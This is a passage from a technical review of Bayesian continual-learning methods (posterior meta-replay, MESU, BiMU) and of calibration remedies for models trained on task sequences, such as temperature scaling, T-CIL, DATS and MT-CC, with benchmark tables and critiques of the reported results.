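Another response is to give each task its own posterior over the weights instead of looking for one that suits every task. Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021) do this in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning*. Storing every posterior separately would take too much memory, so they train a hypernetwork, which takes a short code for the task and outputs the means and variances of another network's weights. In their image experiments, the hypernetwork and the codes together had fewer parameters than the network that classified the images.

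The hypernetwork could itself forget, so the program saves a copy of it before each new task. During training, the program penalises any change in the distributions that the hypernetwork produces for the old codes. This replays old posteriors without needing old images. The method forgot almost nothing on the benchmarks, and because each task has its own posterior, the method does not have to compromise between conflicting tasks.

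When the task label is missing, the difficulty moves to choosing the right posterior. For each task, Henning and colleagues average the network's predictions for an image over draws of the weights, then choose the task whose averaged prediction has the lowest entropy. They gave EWC and VCL separate output layers and chose the task for them in the same way.

| Method | Old inputs stored per task | Split MNIST, task given | Split MNIST, task inferred | Split CIFAR-10, task given | Split CIFAR-10, task inferred |
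|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | None | 96.4% | 47.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| VCL | None | 96.5% | 58.8% | 61.1% | 16.0% |
| Meta-replay, one value per weight | None | 99.7% | 70.9% | 93.8% | 54.8% |
| Meta-replay, Gaussian weights | None | 99.7% | 71.7% | 95.4% | 61.9% |
| Meta-replay, Gaussian weights and stored inputs | 100 | 98.5% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 64.8% |

EWC scores about 20% on Split MNIST with the usual single output layer, so inferring the task more than doubled its accuracy. With Gaussian weights, meta-replay reached 71.7% without storing any images, well above BAdam's 41%. Almost all its errors came from choosing the wrong task, which happened for roughly 28% of the digits. Separate networks did no better, so the hypernetwork does not cause these errors. In the last row, after the final task, the program uses the stored inputs to make each posterior less certain about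 images from the other tasks. This helped greatly with digits but only a little with photographs.

The versions in the third and fourth rows differ only in whether each task has a distribution over the weights, so comparing them isolates the value of weight uncertainty. Including the distribution adds less than one point of accuracy on the digits and about seven on the photographs. The gain on photographs is evidence that variation between draws of the weights can help a learner recognise unfamiliar inputs, though accuracy doesn't measure whether the learner's confidence was right.

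Henning and colleagues nearly eliminated the errors by choosing a task for 100 images at once, which raised accuracy to 99.7% on the digits and 92.9% on the photographs. They compare this to an agent looking at an object from several angles before deciding what it is. But the method assumes that all 100 images belong to the same task, which would be false if the system met a new condition halfway through the batch.

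## Shrinking weight variance and deliberate forgetting

When a Bayesian learner keeps all its evidence, each update adds the curvature of the new data to a weight's precision, so the weight variance approaches zero on a long stream. The network then gradually stops learning, because methods such as BGD scale each training step by this variance, σ². Its epistemic uncertainty also disappears, because every draw of the weights gives almost the same prediction. Some recent methods avoid both problems by deliberately forgetting old data.

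### How repetition shrinks the variance

Suppose a weight starts with a variance of 0.01, which is a precision of 100, and each batch adds a curvature of 0.01. After a million batches, the precision is 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,100, and the variance is about 0.0001. A gradient that would have moved the weight's mean by 0.01 at the start now moves it by about 0.0001, and samples of the weight have about a tenth of their original standard deviation.

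This certainty would be justified if all million batches were new and came from an unchanging source. But repeated data count as fresh evidence, as when BGD makes many passes over the same images. A month of footage of an empty corridor would therefore shrink the variance while adding very little information. The variance also keeps shrinking when the data conflict, as in the earlier example of one mean fitted to data around −1 and +1.

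Researchers sometimes use the term "catastrophic remembering" for the resulting inability to learn. It comes from the same variance-scaled steps that protect old tasks. The learning rule in *Bayesian continual learning via spiking neural networks* also uses these steps.

### A posterior with a limited memory

Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), the method of Bonnet and colleagues, aims for a posterior that depends only on the last N datasets. As in BGD, a dataset can be a single batch. When a new dataset D_new arrives and the oldest one, D_old, leaves the window, Bayes' rule gives

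new posterior ∝ old posterior × p(D_new | θ) / p(D_old | θ)

The multiplication adds the new evidence and the division removes the old. But a learner that has deleted D_old cannot compute that dataset's likelihood, so Bonnet and colleagues assume that every dataset in the window has the same likelihood. Dividing out one likelihood then removes one Nth of the total evidence.

Bonnet and colleagues call this an assumption of equal marginal likelihood, but the derivation requires a stronger assumption. The marginal likelihood is a single number for each dataset, the likelihood averaged over the prior, so two datasets can have the same value while favouring opposite weights. For example, data around −1 and their mirror image around +1 have the same marginal likelihood under a prior centred on 0. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks differ in size, difficulty and distribution, but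 they defend the assumption because it leads to a simple rule that works in their experiments.

For small steps, the rule is

σ ← σ − ½ σ² E[gε] + σ (σ²_prior − σ²) / (2N σ²_prior)

μ ← μ − σ² E[g] + σ² (μ_prior − μ) / (N σ²_prior)

The terms with E are essentially BGD's update. The last term in each line pulls the weight back towards its prior, which has mean μ_prior and variance σ²_prior. The effect on σ is easier to see in terms of precision. If the data have curvature H, each update changes the precision by about

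H − (1/N) × (1/σ² − 1/σ²_prior)

The new data add H, and the weight loses one Nth of the precision that earlier data contributed. Gain and loss balance when

σ² = 1 / (NH + 1/σ²_prior)

For the weight in the example, with H = 0.01, σ²_prior = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the variance settles at 1 / (100 + 100) = 0.005.

| Updates | Variance without forgetting | Variance with N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
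| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0061 |
| 100,000 | 0.0009 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

After a million updates, the same gradient moves the weight about 50 times as far with forgetting as without it.

Although the derivation starts from a window, the resulting rule forgets gradually. Each update reduces the weight of all earlier batches by the same fraction, so a batch keeps 37% of its original weight after N further updates and 5% after 3N. Online EWC's decay factor γ works in much the same way as MESU's 1 − 1/N, but MESU applies the decay at every batch and also draws the means back to the prior. As N grows without limit, the forgetting vanishes, and MESU matches FOO-VB Diagonal, the mean-field version of the fixed-point method that followed BGD, as long as the steps are small.

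N also affects the width of the posterior. Raising N from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers the settled variance in the example from 0.005 to 0.0009, even if the extra batches contain nothing new. Choosing N for memory or accuracy therefore also changes the stated uncertainty, as does choosing λ in EWC or β in tempered VCL.

### MESU on long and repetitive streams

The main test was a sequence of 200 Permuted MNIST tasks. Bonnet and colleagues trained a network with only 50 hidden units on one image at a time, going through each task once. They set N to 300,000 images, or five tasks. After the last task, average accuracy on the five most recent tasks was 91.3% for MESU, 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for Synaptic Intelligence. Unlike MESU, the other two methods were given the task boundaries. However, the score covers exactly the five tasks that MESU's window was set to hold, while the other two methods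 were tuned for accuracy on the first ten tasks.

FOO-VB Diagonal has no forgetting mechanism, and its accuracy on each newly learned task fell to around 70% as the sequence went on. MESU's accuracy on its five latest tasks stayed near 90% throughout. But FOO-VB Diagonal had the higher average accuracy over all 200 tasks, so the better method depends on whether the old tasks will come back.

The best window also depends on network width. Narrow networks were most accurate on the last five tasks with a window of about five tasks, while wider ones benefited from windows of 20 or more. Wider networks also kept some of their uncertainty at large N because more of their weights remained free to change.

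In the test against Fashion-MNIST clothing, MESU's uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones well, while FOO-VB Diagonal was the worst method, behind even those with no weight distribution. So a posterior over the weights did not help once its variances had collapsed.

In a second experiment, the task never changed, and the networks trained on the 60,000 images of ordinary MNIST for 1,000 epochs. FOO-VB Diagonal's variances collapsed and it lost the ability to tell digits from unfamiliar images, while MESU's AUC stayed close to 1. (The unfamiliar images are Permuted MNIST in the article's text but Fashion-MNIST in a caption.) MESU's variances also collapsed when N, which controls the length of its memory, was set to 10¹⁵. Nothing else differed between the two MESU runs, which is good evidence that the lack of forgetting caused the collapse.

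Forgetting corrects for repetition only indirectly, though. With N = 180,000, MESU in effect counts each MNIST image three times, which is far better than 1,000 but still too many. A learner that identified repeated images could count each one once and would not need to forget. Long training can also destroy uncertainty in networks with a single value per weight, which have no weight variance to shrink. In this test, those networks lost their ability to detect unfamiliar images because some of their outputs became overconfident.

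The animal experiment used photographs of five families, such as felines, with four species in each. Every task contained one species per family, and the network had to identify the family, which makes the test domain-incremental. After training on three of the four tasks, MESU averaged 93% accuracy on the first task and 74% on the fourth, whose species it had not yet seen. Plain sequential training averaged 72% and 65%. The averages cover 50 runs with different combinations of species. The experiment included no other method for reducing forgetting, so it only shows that MESU improves on plain sequential training.

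MESU's epistemic uncertainty also separated whales, which belong to none of the five families, from the animals in the test set. But whales were new only to the small network being trained. Its inputs came from a frozen image model already trained on ImageNet, which contains whales.

The network learned to classify photographs, first in the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then in ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, with a separate output layer for each task. MESU had higher average accuracy than EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and plain training with Adam. Bonnet and colleagues then cut each task into as many as 16 pieces and cycled through them, so that the network kept returning to earlier tasks. EWC and Synaptic Intelligence did much worse on this mixed stream, while MESU still beat Adam by 2 to 17 percentage points. This fits MESU's design, which ignores task boundaries, but the settings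 for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence came from the unmixed sequence, and new settings might have recovered part of the loss.

In the CIFAR runs, the nominal window N is a poor guide to how long the network remembers, because memory also depends on the learning rate of σ. Bonnet and colleagues set N to 500,000 batches, far more than the whole sequence contained, but gave σ a learning rate of 66. By their analysis, σ adjusts over a period of N divided by that rate, or about 7,600 batches.

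The main text of the article reports how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but it reports no calibration error. The claims made for the method are broader. In slides about the work, Bonnet and colleagues wrote that safety-critical settings need uncertainties so that people can trust a model's predictions. C2N, a nanoscience laboratory at Université Paris-Saclay where several of them work, credits MESU with "reliable measures of uncertainty". An AUC close to 1 supports using MESU to flag unfamiliar images, but it is not evidence of calibration.

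### Binary weights

Small devices can save energy by using networks whose weights are only −1 or +1. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cottart, Ballet and colleagues, 2026) adapts MESU to such networks. The resulting method, BiMU, stores one number a for each weight, and the weight is +1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)). At a = 0, both signs are equally likely and the variance is 1. At a = 3, the probability of +1 is 99.8% and the variance is 0.01. Without forgetting, evidence keeps pushing a away from zero until the weight almost never changes sign. This saturation is the binary form of variance collapse.

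BiMU's update is

a ← a − η [ g + (a − a_prior) / (N cosh² a) ]

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to a, and the second term pulls a back towards its prior value. The step size η comes from

1/η = 1/cosh² a + 2g tanh a + 1/α + 2|g|

The last term is always large enough to offset a negative second term, so η never exceeds the limit α. The step also depends on direction. With a = 3, α = 1 and a slope of size 1, η is 0.98 when the slope favours the weight's present sign and 0.20 when it opposes that sign. The rule therefore strengthens an established weight about five times as fast as it weakens one, which protects old knowledge but does not prevent saturation.

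Only the limit on the step and the pull towards the prior keep weights from saturating. The pull is strongest on undecided weights and almost vanishes on saturated ones. With a prior value of 0, it is proportional to a / cosh² a, which is 0.42 at a = 1 but only 0.0009 at a = 5. If η could grow as the exact solution requires, it would cancel the cosh² a, and every weight would drift back towards the prior at the same relative rate. Because η is limited, BiMU can keep a weight from saturating but can do little to reverse saturation once it has happened.

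Cottart and colleagues tested BiMU on 1,000 Permuted MNIST tasks, with 100 hidden units and one pass through each task. The table gives accuracy on the last five tasks and the AUC for telling the digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing. BayesBiNN is a Bayesian method for binary weights that has no deliberate forgetting. Synaptic Metaplasticity, from *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks*, makes established weights progressively harder to flip.

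| Method | Weights | Told when tasks change | Accuracy on last five tasks | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | Binary | No | 90.3% | 0.99 |
| BayesBiNN | Binary | Yes | 41.1% | 0.57 |
| Synaptic Metaplasticity | Binary | Yes | 10.3% | Not reported |
| No protection | Binary | No | 29.4% | 0.69 |
| MESU | Real-valued | No | 91.7% | 0.95 |
| Online EWC | Real-valued | Yes | 81.8% | 0.66 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | Real-valued | Yes | 74.4% | 0.66 |
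| No protection | Real-valued | No | 66.6% | 0.87 |

The two methods with deliberate forgetting clearly learn new tasks best late in the sequence. Some of the other methods were weak from the start. Synaptic Metaplasticity, for example, reached only 71% when it had a single task to learn.

The tradeoff was that BiMU forgot earlier tasks. Its accuracy on a task fell by an average of 82 percentage points between learning that task and finishing the sequence. It had learned most tasks to a little over 90% accuracy, so its average on old tasks must have ended up close to the 10% expected from guessing. Synaptic Metaplasticity lost only 0.1 points, but it had learned almost nothing to begin with.

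Forgetting also explains only part of BiMU's success. The network used a new activation function, the rule that decides whether a unit switches on. In a shorter test with 100 tasks, the usual activation function lowered BiMU's accuracy from 90.3% to 81.8% and its AUC from 0.99 to 0.76. Changing N in the same test gave these results:

| N | Accuracy on last five tasks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.1% | 0.99 |
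| 400 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| 700 | 90.3% | 0.99 |
| 1,900 | 86.6% | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 83.7% | 0.94 |
| BayesBiNN, no forgetting | 67.9% | 0.75 |

Even with N = 100,000, where little forgetting remains, BiMU stayed well ahead of BayesBiNN, so the bounded step probably matters too. In the top row, with N = 100, the network misclassified almost three-quarters of the digits but still separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, so a high AUC does not guarantee accurate classification.

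The ranking by AUC also changed with the size of the network. When Cottart and colleagues repeated the 1,000 tasks with 2,000 hidden units, BiMU's AUC was 1.00 and MESU's fell to 0.86. An unprotected real-valued network without a weight distribution scored 0.98.

Cottart and colleagues point out that N no longer counts batches in BiMU. In the 1,000-task run, N was 700 and each batch was one image, yet by their update formula even an undecided weight would need about 80,000 images, more than a whole task, to move 63% of the way back to the prior. Finding a useful N requires a search, which in this case used ten separate tasks.

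### Using disagreement to request labels

Uncertainty that persists through a long data stream can also help a system decide what to learn from. Cottart and colleagues tested this on OpenLORIS-Object, an object-image dataset designed around conditions that are difficult for robots. Its 12 tasks use the same object classes but vary the lighting, occlusion, image corruption and clutter, each at three levels of difficulty. A frozen image model, VGG19, converted each image into 25,088 features, and a single layer of weights learned from 8,192 of them. Because the frozen model cannot forget, the experiment tests continual learning only in the final classifier.

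In the standard test, with every label supplied, there was little forgetting to prevent. BiMU averaged 89.2% over the 12 tasks, and an unprotected real-valued classifier averaged 86.3%. After the experimenters rescaled each feature using statistics from the training data, the unprotected classifier reached 92.3% and BiMU 91.0%. Cottart and colleagues argue that a device on a live stream would not have those statistics in advance. A held-out class, toys, was also easy to detect, with an AUC of 1.00 for both BiMU's epistemic uncertainty and the unprotected classifier's ordinary output uncertainty.

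The labelling test used a training set from which 50–80% of the rarer classes' images had been removed. For each new image, BiMU drew ten sets of weights and counted how many disagreed with the most common answer. It requested a label and trained on the image only if the disagreement reached a threshold. With labels for 3.1% of the images, it reached 88.7% accuracy, against 87.8% when it trained on every image. The spread between runs was 1.9 points, so this difference could be chance, but matching full training with about a thirtieth of the labels is still useful. With 4.0% of the labels, accuracy was 90.9%. Most of the gain came from the rare classes, because BiMU skipped many redundant images of common ones.

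Selective training also greatly reduces computation. On a small microcontroller, a training update took about 19 times as long as a prediction. Cottart and colleagues estimate that selective training with two draws per image would take 45 milliseconds per image, compared with 559 milliseconds for training on every image.

The threshold must be chosen carefully, because a stricter one that used 1.4% of the labels lowered accuracy to 79%, and a very strict one stopped nearly all learning and left accuracy at 9%. BiMU also fails to request a label when familiar-looking inputs acquire a new correct answer, because the draws continue to agree on the old one. This might happen to a warehouse robot if the rules about which boxes it may lift changed.

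On the same data, BayesBiNN detected unfamiliar images well, but choosing training examples by its disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random. This is another reason to evaluate each use of uncertainty separately. Cottart and colleagues credit BiMU with "calibrated uncertainty", but they measured accuracy, AUC and the number of labels saved, and reported no calibration error for any method.

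### A rare hazard outside the window

MESU and BiMU forget an event according to how much data has arrived since, regardless of how much the event mattered. Suppose a delivery robot makes one update per second with N = 600,000, or about a week of updates. It meets black ice one morning in January and not again until the next winter. After three weeks, the evidence from that morning has 5% of its original influence, and after five weeks, less than 1%. That evidence was never strongly protected either, because a few minutes on ice add very little precision compared with a week on dry pavement.

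The robot's response the next time it meets ice depends on what has happened to its weights. A weight that only the ice had constrained might have the variance of 0.005 from the earlier example and a prior mean of 0. Under MESU's rule, its mean would fall to 54% of its old value after N updates and to about 10% after 3N, while its variance would climb back almost to the prior's 0.01. If the response to ice depended on many weights like this one, the robot would have lost the skill, but different draws of the weights might produce different responses, a sign that the situation was unfamiliar. This is the best case for deliberate forgetting, because the system at least becomes uncertain about what it has forgotten.

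But weights in a neural network usually serve several purposes. If later training on dry pavement has given the same weights new values with small variances, predictions from different weight samples could all be the same wrong answer. The AUC tests don't show which outcome is more likely, because they compare the latest task with pictures of clothing. A more relevant test would train a network on 200 tasks and then measure its confidence on the first.

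A longer window is a poor solution. To cover a full year at one update per second, N would need to be about 31.5 million. With the same curvature of 0.01, the variance would settle near 0.000003, roughly 1,600 times smaller than with N = 10,000, and the robot would hardly be able to learn anything else. A larger network would leave more weights free, which would ease the conflict but not remove it. Requesting labels does not help while the hazard is absent, because there are no images of it to label.

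Bonnet and colleagues suggest combining MESU with a small store of "rare but critical samples" where some replay is acceptable. This would probably preserve the model's memory of the hazard better than any choice of N, but through stored data instead of weight uncertainty. Someone would also have to recognise the critical samples and save them while they were still available.

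## Measured calibration of models trained on a sequence of tasks

The tests of MESU and BiMU covered accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images, but not calibration. Most research on the calibration of continual learners dates from 2024 or later and uses ordinary networks with a single value for each weight. Large calibration errors occur even in networks that keep much of their accuracy on earlier tasks, and the best remedies so far depend on stored examples. Very few experiments have measured calibration in a Bayesian continual learner.

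### How forgetting upsets calibration

Ordinary training does not ensure that a network's confidence on old tasks falls as far as its accuracy, so forgetting can leave it miscalibrated. A class-incremental network learns to give high outputs to new classes, and then assigns many old images to them with high confidence. Li and colleagues found that plain sequential training on Split MNIST left a network with 19.9% accuracy and an ECE of 70.3%. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 90%.

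Replay helps, but training repeatedly on the same few stored images makes the network nearly certain about them. Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025) found in *T-CIL* that after ten CIFAR-100 tasks, a replay network classified almost all its stored training images correctly but did much worse on unseen images from the old tasks. Some of the network's certainty about the stored images probably carries over to these unseen ones, including those it gets wrong.

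In *MT-CC*, Yun, Choi and Han (2026) tracked the gap between confidence and accuracy through ten tasks. The gap generally widened, at a different rate for each task, and by the end it was mostly larger for old tasks than for the newest one. They also sorted predictions by margin, the difference between the network's two highest outputs. Overconfidence grew with the margin in the continual learner, but not in a network trained on all the classes together. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting predictions would therefore protect a user less than the stated confidences suggest.

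Confidence can also fall faster than accuracy. Suppose a network assigns 90% probability to the right class, and later training adds 90 classes that receive 0.5% each, leaving the right class with about 50%. The right class still ranks first, so the answer is correct, but the network is now underconfident.

### Errors that cancel in a pooled score

Overconfidence on old tasks and underconfidence on new ones can hide each other. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.80, half of them on old tasks and half on the newest:

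| Predictions | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 500 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Newest task | 500 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| All together | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

All 1,000 predictions fall into the same bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so the pooled ECE is zero. But a user who relies on that confidence would expect 100 errors on the old tasks, and the network makes 175. The pooled ECE also depends on the mix of inputs. If old conditions return and make up 90% of the inputs, the same network's accuracy drops to 0.68 and its pooled ECE rises to 0.12.

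Studies differ in how much they pool test results across tasks. Li and colleagues score the test images from all tasks together at the end of training. Yun and colleagues follow the protocol of Hwang and colleagues, scoring all the classes seen so far after each task and then averaging these scores. In both cases, errors on old and new tasks can cancel out. Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, calculate the ECE of each task separately and average the results, which would give 0.15 in the example. Figures from different studies are therefore not comparable, even when the test images are the same.

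### Four benchmarks without weight distributions

Li and colleagues carried out the first broad study of calibration in continual learning. They used Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-100, EuroSAT (satellite images of ten types of land use), and a sequence of five Atari games in which the network had to predict a trained player's moves. The Atari test is domain-incremental and the others are class-incremental.

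The experiments compared plain sequential training, replay and DER++, which stores the network's earlier outputs along with the old examples and penalises later changes to those outputs. The table gives the ECE before any correction, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | EuroSAT | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 70.3% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 34.6% |
| Replay | 3.8% | 38.4% | 11.1% | 48.9% |
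| DER++ | 2.0% | 36.5% | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| All data at once | 4.5% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

On Split MNIST, replay and DER++ were better calibrated than a network trained on all the tasks at once, so good calibration on this benchmark is weak evidence of good calibration on harder ones. The Atari results show especially clearly that reducing forgetting does not necessarily improve calibration. Replay raised accuracy there from 20.6% to 29.3%, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 34.6% to 48.9%.

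The study shows that calibration suffers in continual learning, but it does not test whether weight uncertainty would help, because none of the three strategies keeps a distribution over the weights.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy for miscalibration leaves the trained weights alone. A classifier produces a raw output z_i, or logit, for each class and converts these logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by one positive number T:

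p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98% at T = 1, 88% at T = 2 and 73% at T = 4. The class with the largest logit always stays first, so applying the correction after training does not change the network's accuracy. A program chooses T by minimising the negative log-likelihood on examples held out from training.

A continual learner usually has held-out examples only from its newest task. Suppose every prediction has logits of 4 and 0, and the network is right 98% of the time on the new task and 73% on the old ones. Fitting the temperature T on the new task alone gives T = 1, which leaves the old tasks overconfident by 25 points. Fitting T on equal numbers of old and new examples gives about 2.2 and a confidence of 86% on every prediction. The old tasks are then overconfident by about 12.5 points and the new one is underconfident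 by the same amount, even though the expected calibration error (ECE) on the pooled examples is zero.

The conflict also appears in trained networks. Hwang and colleagues found that the gap between the temperature fitted on the newest task and the best temperature for all tasks together grew with each task. Serra and Buettner fitted a temperature to each task using its own held-out images. The best value fluctuated among the old tasks and was lower for the most recent ones.

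Li and colleagues tried to correct the bias by storing some held-out examples from every task, a method they call Replayed Calibration. They combined it with temperature scaling and with matrix scaling, which replaces the logits z by Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of offsets. For DER++ on Split CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fitted on the newest task alone gave an ECE of 37.3%, no better than applying no calibration. Adding the stored examples reduced it to 8.5%.

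Part of that improvement may come from replay, since fitting W and b to labelled old examples amounts to training an extra output layer. With 100 classes, that layer has 10,100 parameters. On Split MNIST, the same procedure raised the accuracy of plain sequential training from 19.9% to 37.8%. A stricter comparison would give the ordinary replay method the same additional images to train on.

A lower ECE can also come with lower accuracy. Li and colleagues left each fitted temperature in the network while it trained on the next task, so the correction could affect what the network learned. Temperature scaling with stored examples reduced the ECE of replay on Split CIFAR-100 from 38.4% to 14.6%, but accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3%.

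### Calibrating on altered training images

Holding back old examples for calibration lowers accuracy. When Hwang and colleagues reserved a quarter of the memory this way, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 53.6%, against 56.3% when the network trained on all of it. But fitting T on images the network has trained on doesn't work, because the network gets nearly all of them right, so the fit lowers T and raises the network's confidence.

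Their method, T-CIL, alters the stored training images until the network starts to make mistakes on them. It changes each image x by a small amount ε per pixel, in the direction that makes a chosen wrong class y′ more likely:

x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y′))

Here L is the loss the network would have if y′ were the correct label, and ∇ₓ is its slope with respect to the pixels. For an old-task image, y′ is the class whose average internal features are closest to the image's, so the network's prediction is easy to change. For a new-task image, y′ is the class whose average features are farthest away. The same ε therefore causes more mistakes on old tasks, which roughly imitates the network's lower accuracy on them.

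The program chooses ε using the newest task, for which it has held-out images. It fits a temperature to those images, then searches for the ε at which fitting to altered training images from the same task gives the same temperature. Finally, it alters all the stored images by that amount and fits a single temperature to them.

On CIFAR-100, with 2,000 stored images and 500 held-out images from the newest task, T-CIL reduced ECE from 27.7% to 5.7%. Ordinary temperature scaling on the held-out images reduced it only to 16.3%. Steering every image towards its closest class, its farthest class or a random one gave an ECE between 14.5% and 16.4%, so most of T-CIL's advantage comes from treating old and new images differently.

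A model may not make the same errors on altered images as on forgotten ones, but Hwang and colleagues found that the altered images reproduce the trend. Between the fifth task and the tenth, the accuracy gap between new and old tasks grew from 38 to 60 points, and the corresponding gap on the altered images grew from 18 to 44. The method works less well in some other settings. It left an ECE of 17.7% on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny-ImageNet it slightly increased the error of one learning method that already rescales its outputs for the newest classes.

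### More than one temperature

DATS adjusts the temperature according to how far an input seems to be from the current task. It calculates the average features of each class, its prototype, from a store of held-out examples. The distance d_c of class c is one minus the cosine similarity between its prototype and the most similar prototype from the newest task, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The temperature is then

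T(d_c) = w_c d_c + T_base

where the program fits T_base and a weight w_c for each class to the stored held-out examples. At test time, it assigns each image in a batch to the closest prototype, takes the most common classes until they cover at least 60% of the batch, and uses their average distance to set a single temperature for the whole batch.

Serra and Buettner tested DATS on photographs and on medical images in which the later classes were rarer. The table gives the ECE averaged over the separate tasks and, after the slash, how much recalibration changed the newest task's ECE. A positive change means recalibration worsened calibration on the newest task.

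| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 35.6% | 38.1% | 16.5% |
| Replayed Calibration | 10.0% / +6.4 | 14.5% / +7.2 | 14.3% / +14.8 |
| T-CIL | 9.6% / +7.1 | 10.5% / +16.8 | 13.1% / +9.6 |
| DATS | 7.6% / −1.3 | 11.8% / −2.7 | 12.5% / −1.9 |

T-CIL had the lower average calibration error on Tiny-ImageNet, but it worsened calibration on the newest task. On skin lesions, DATS's lead is smaller than its spread between runs, so its clearest benefit there is that it avoids worsening calibration on the newest and rarest classes. A doctor might particularly need a reliable warning for these classes, although a network with 49% accuracy on this test is far from ready for a clinic.

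DATS can do without task labels only because it assumes that each batch comes from a single task. A camera that alternates between familiar and new conditions would produce mixed batches, and DATS would apply one compromise temperature to all the images in each batch. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that rapidly changing streams may weaken this assumption.

MT-CC chooses a temperature for each input. A small added layer receives the network's class probabilities, the margin, and the total probability given to old classes and to new ones. It sorts inputs into two groups, each with its own temperature. Training also penalises the difference between average confidence and accuracy within each group. The comparison by Yun and colleagues shows how much depends on the calibration data:

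| Method | Calibration data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | None | 28.5% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Temperature scaling | Held-out images, newest task | 24.3% | 16.1% | 27.3% |
| MT-CC | Held-out images, newest task | 21.3% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| T-CIL | Adds altered stored images | 15.3% | 6.0% | 19.0% |
| MT-CC | Adds altered stored images | 10.2% | 4.5% | 15.8% |

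On CIFAR-100, the second temperature produced a modest further gain with the altered images that T-CIL introduced, but made almost no difference without them. Yun and colleagues also tested an idealised version that was given the task each image came from and used a separate temperature for each task. Grouping by confidence and margin worked better than this version, whose ECE was 5.9%. These scores are pooled across tasks, so they do not show that each old task was well calibrated. The comparison also omits DATS.

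Models that forget less are often better calibrated before any correction. On ImageNet, increasing the replay memory from 5,000 to 20,000 images raised accuracy from 33% to 50% and lowered the uncorrected ECE from 30.0% to 16.4%. But the relationship is unreliable. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiments by Hwang and colleagues, a method that adds new parts to the network for each task had higher accuracy than simple replay (47% against 32%) but also a higher ECE (39.0% against 32.6%).

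Another approach changes the training itself. *SAMix* (2025) uses mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, so the network learns to give intermediate predictions for blended images. Blending also adds variety to the few old images kept in memory. Such methods need no separate calibration step, but this form of mixup still relies on stored data.

### Sequentially trained language models

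Language models can also lose calibration without losing accuracy. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) used a continual learning method to train a model first to use software tools and then to answer chemistry questions. The model's stated confidence on the chemistry questions had an ECE of 0.513. A variant of the method that taught the model to base this confidence on how often its own attempts succeeded had the same accuracy but an ECE of 0.126. The paper calls this problem "calibration forgetting", but chemistry was the newest task, so the experiment does not measure calibration on an old one.

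*Continual Calibration* (2026) tested ten standard continual-learning methods on sequences of fine-tuning tasks. All ten preserved accuracy, but none prevented a drift in coverage, the share of cases in which a set of candidate answers contains the right one. The paper proposes a remedy, calibration replay, meant to be used alongside any method that preserves accuracy.

Even if a model has a low ECE after every task, its confidence may not track which questions it answers correctly. Suppose a model used to answer one question correctly and now gets it wrong, while the reverse has happened with another question. If its confidence stays at 50% for both, it looks calibrated before and after, but its confidence reflects neither change. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) therefore tests confidence on questions that one saved version of a model answers correctly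 and another gets wrong. This test would also be useful for models with a weight posterior, since continual training is supposed to change the posterior's uncertainty as well as the model's answers.

### Direct measurements in Bayesian continual learners

Only one study seems to have measured ECE for a weight distribution carried through a sequence of tasks. *Bayesian continual learning via spiking neural networks* (Skatchkovsky, Jang and Simeone, 2022) uses networks whose units communicate through brief pulses, a design intended for low-power chips. The learning rule gives each weight a mean-field Gaussian or, for binary weights, a probability of being +1. The posterior from each task becomes the prior for the next, and predictions are averaged over ten draws of the weights.

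On five-task Split MNIST, the Bayesian network had an ECE of 0.36 and 85% accuracy, while an EWC-type baseline had an ECE of 0.39 and 77% accuracy. The method also replayed 7.5% of the training images, about 450 for each digit. The results table gives only averages over the tasks, so it does not show how well either network was calibrated on the first pair of digits.

The improvement of 0.03 is small compared with the remaining error. The network misclassifies only 15% of the images, so overconfidence can account for at most 15 of the 36 points, and most of the error must be underconfidence. One possible cause is that the network's confidence is averaged over 50 time steps, including early ones when few pulses have arrived. The distribution over the weights did not correct this underconfidence. In the study by Li and colleagues, DER++ had an ECE of 0.02 on Split MNIST with 2,000 stored images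 and no weight distribution, but the networks are too different for a direct comparison.

Skatchkovsky and colleagues did score old tasks separately in a second experiment, plotting each task's ECE throughout training. The experiment used digits recorded by a camera that registers changes in brightness. It again had five tasks and stored examples, this time 10% of the training set. A summary of the work from King's College London describes the ECE as more stable across tasks for the Bayesian networks than for the non-Bayesian ones. The Bayesian networks' average ECE at the end of training was also lower.

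This is the most relevant evidence available, but each task had only 200 test images. If a bin holds 20 predictions made with 80% confidence, its accuracy will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average through chance alone. The networks also differed in accuracy, and the experiment did not test whether temperature scaling would have closed the gap.

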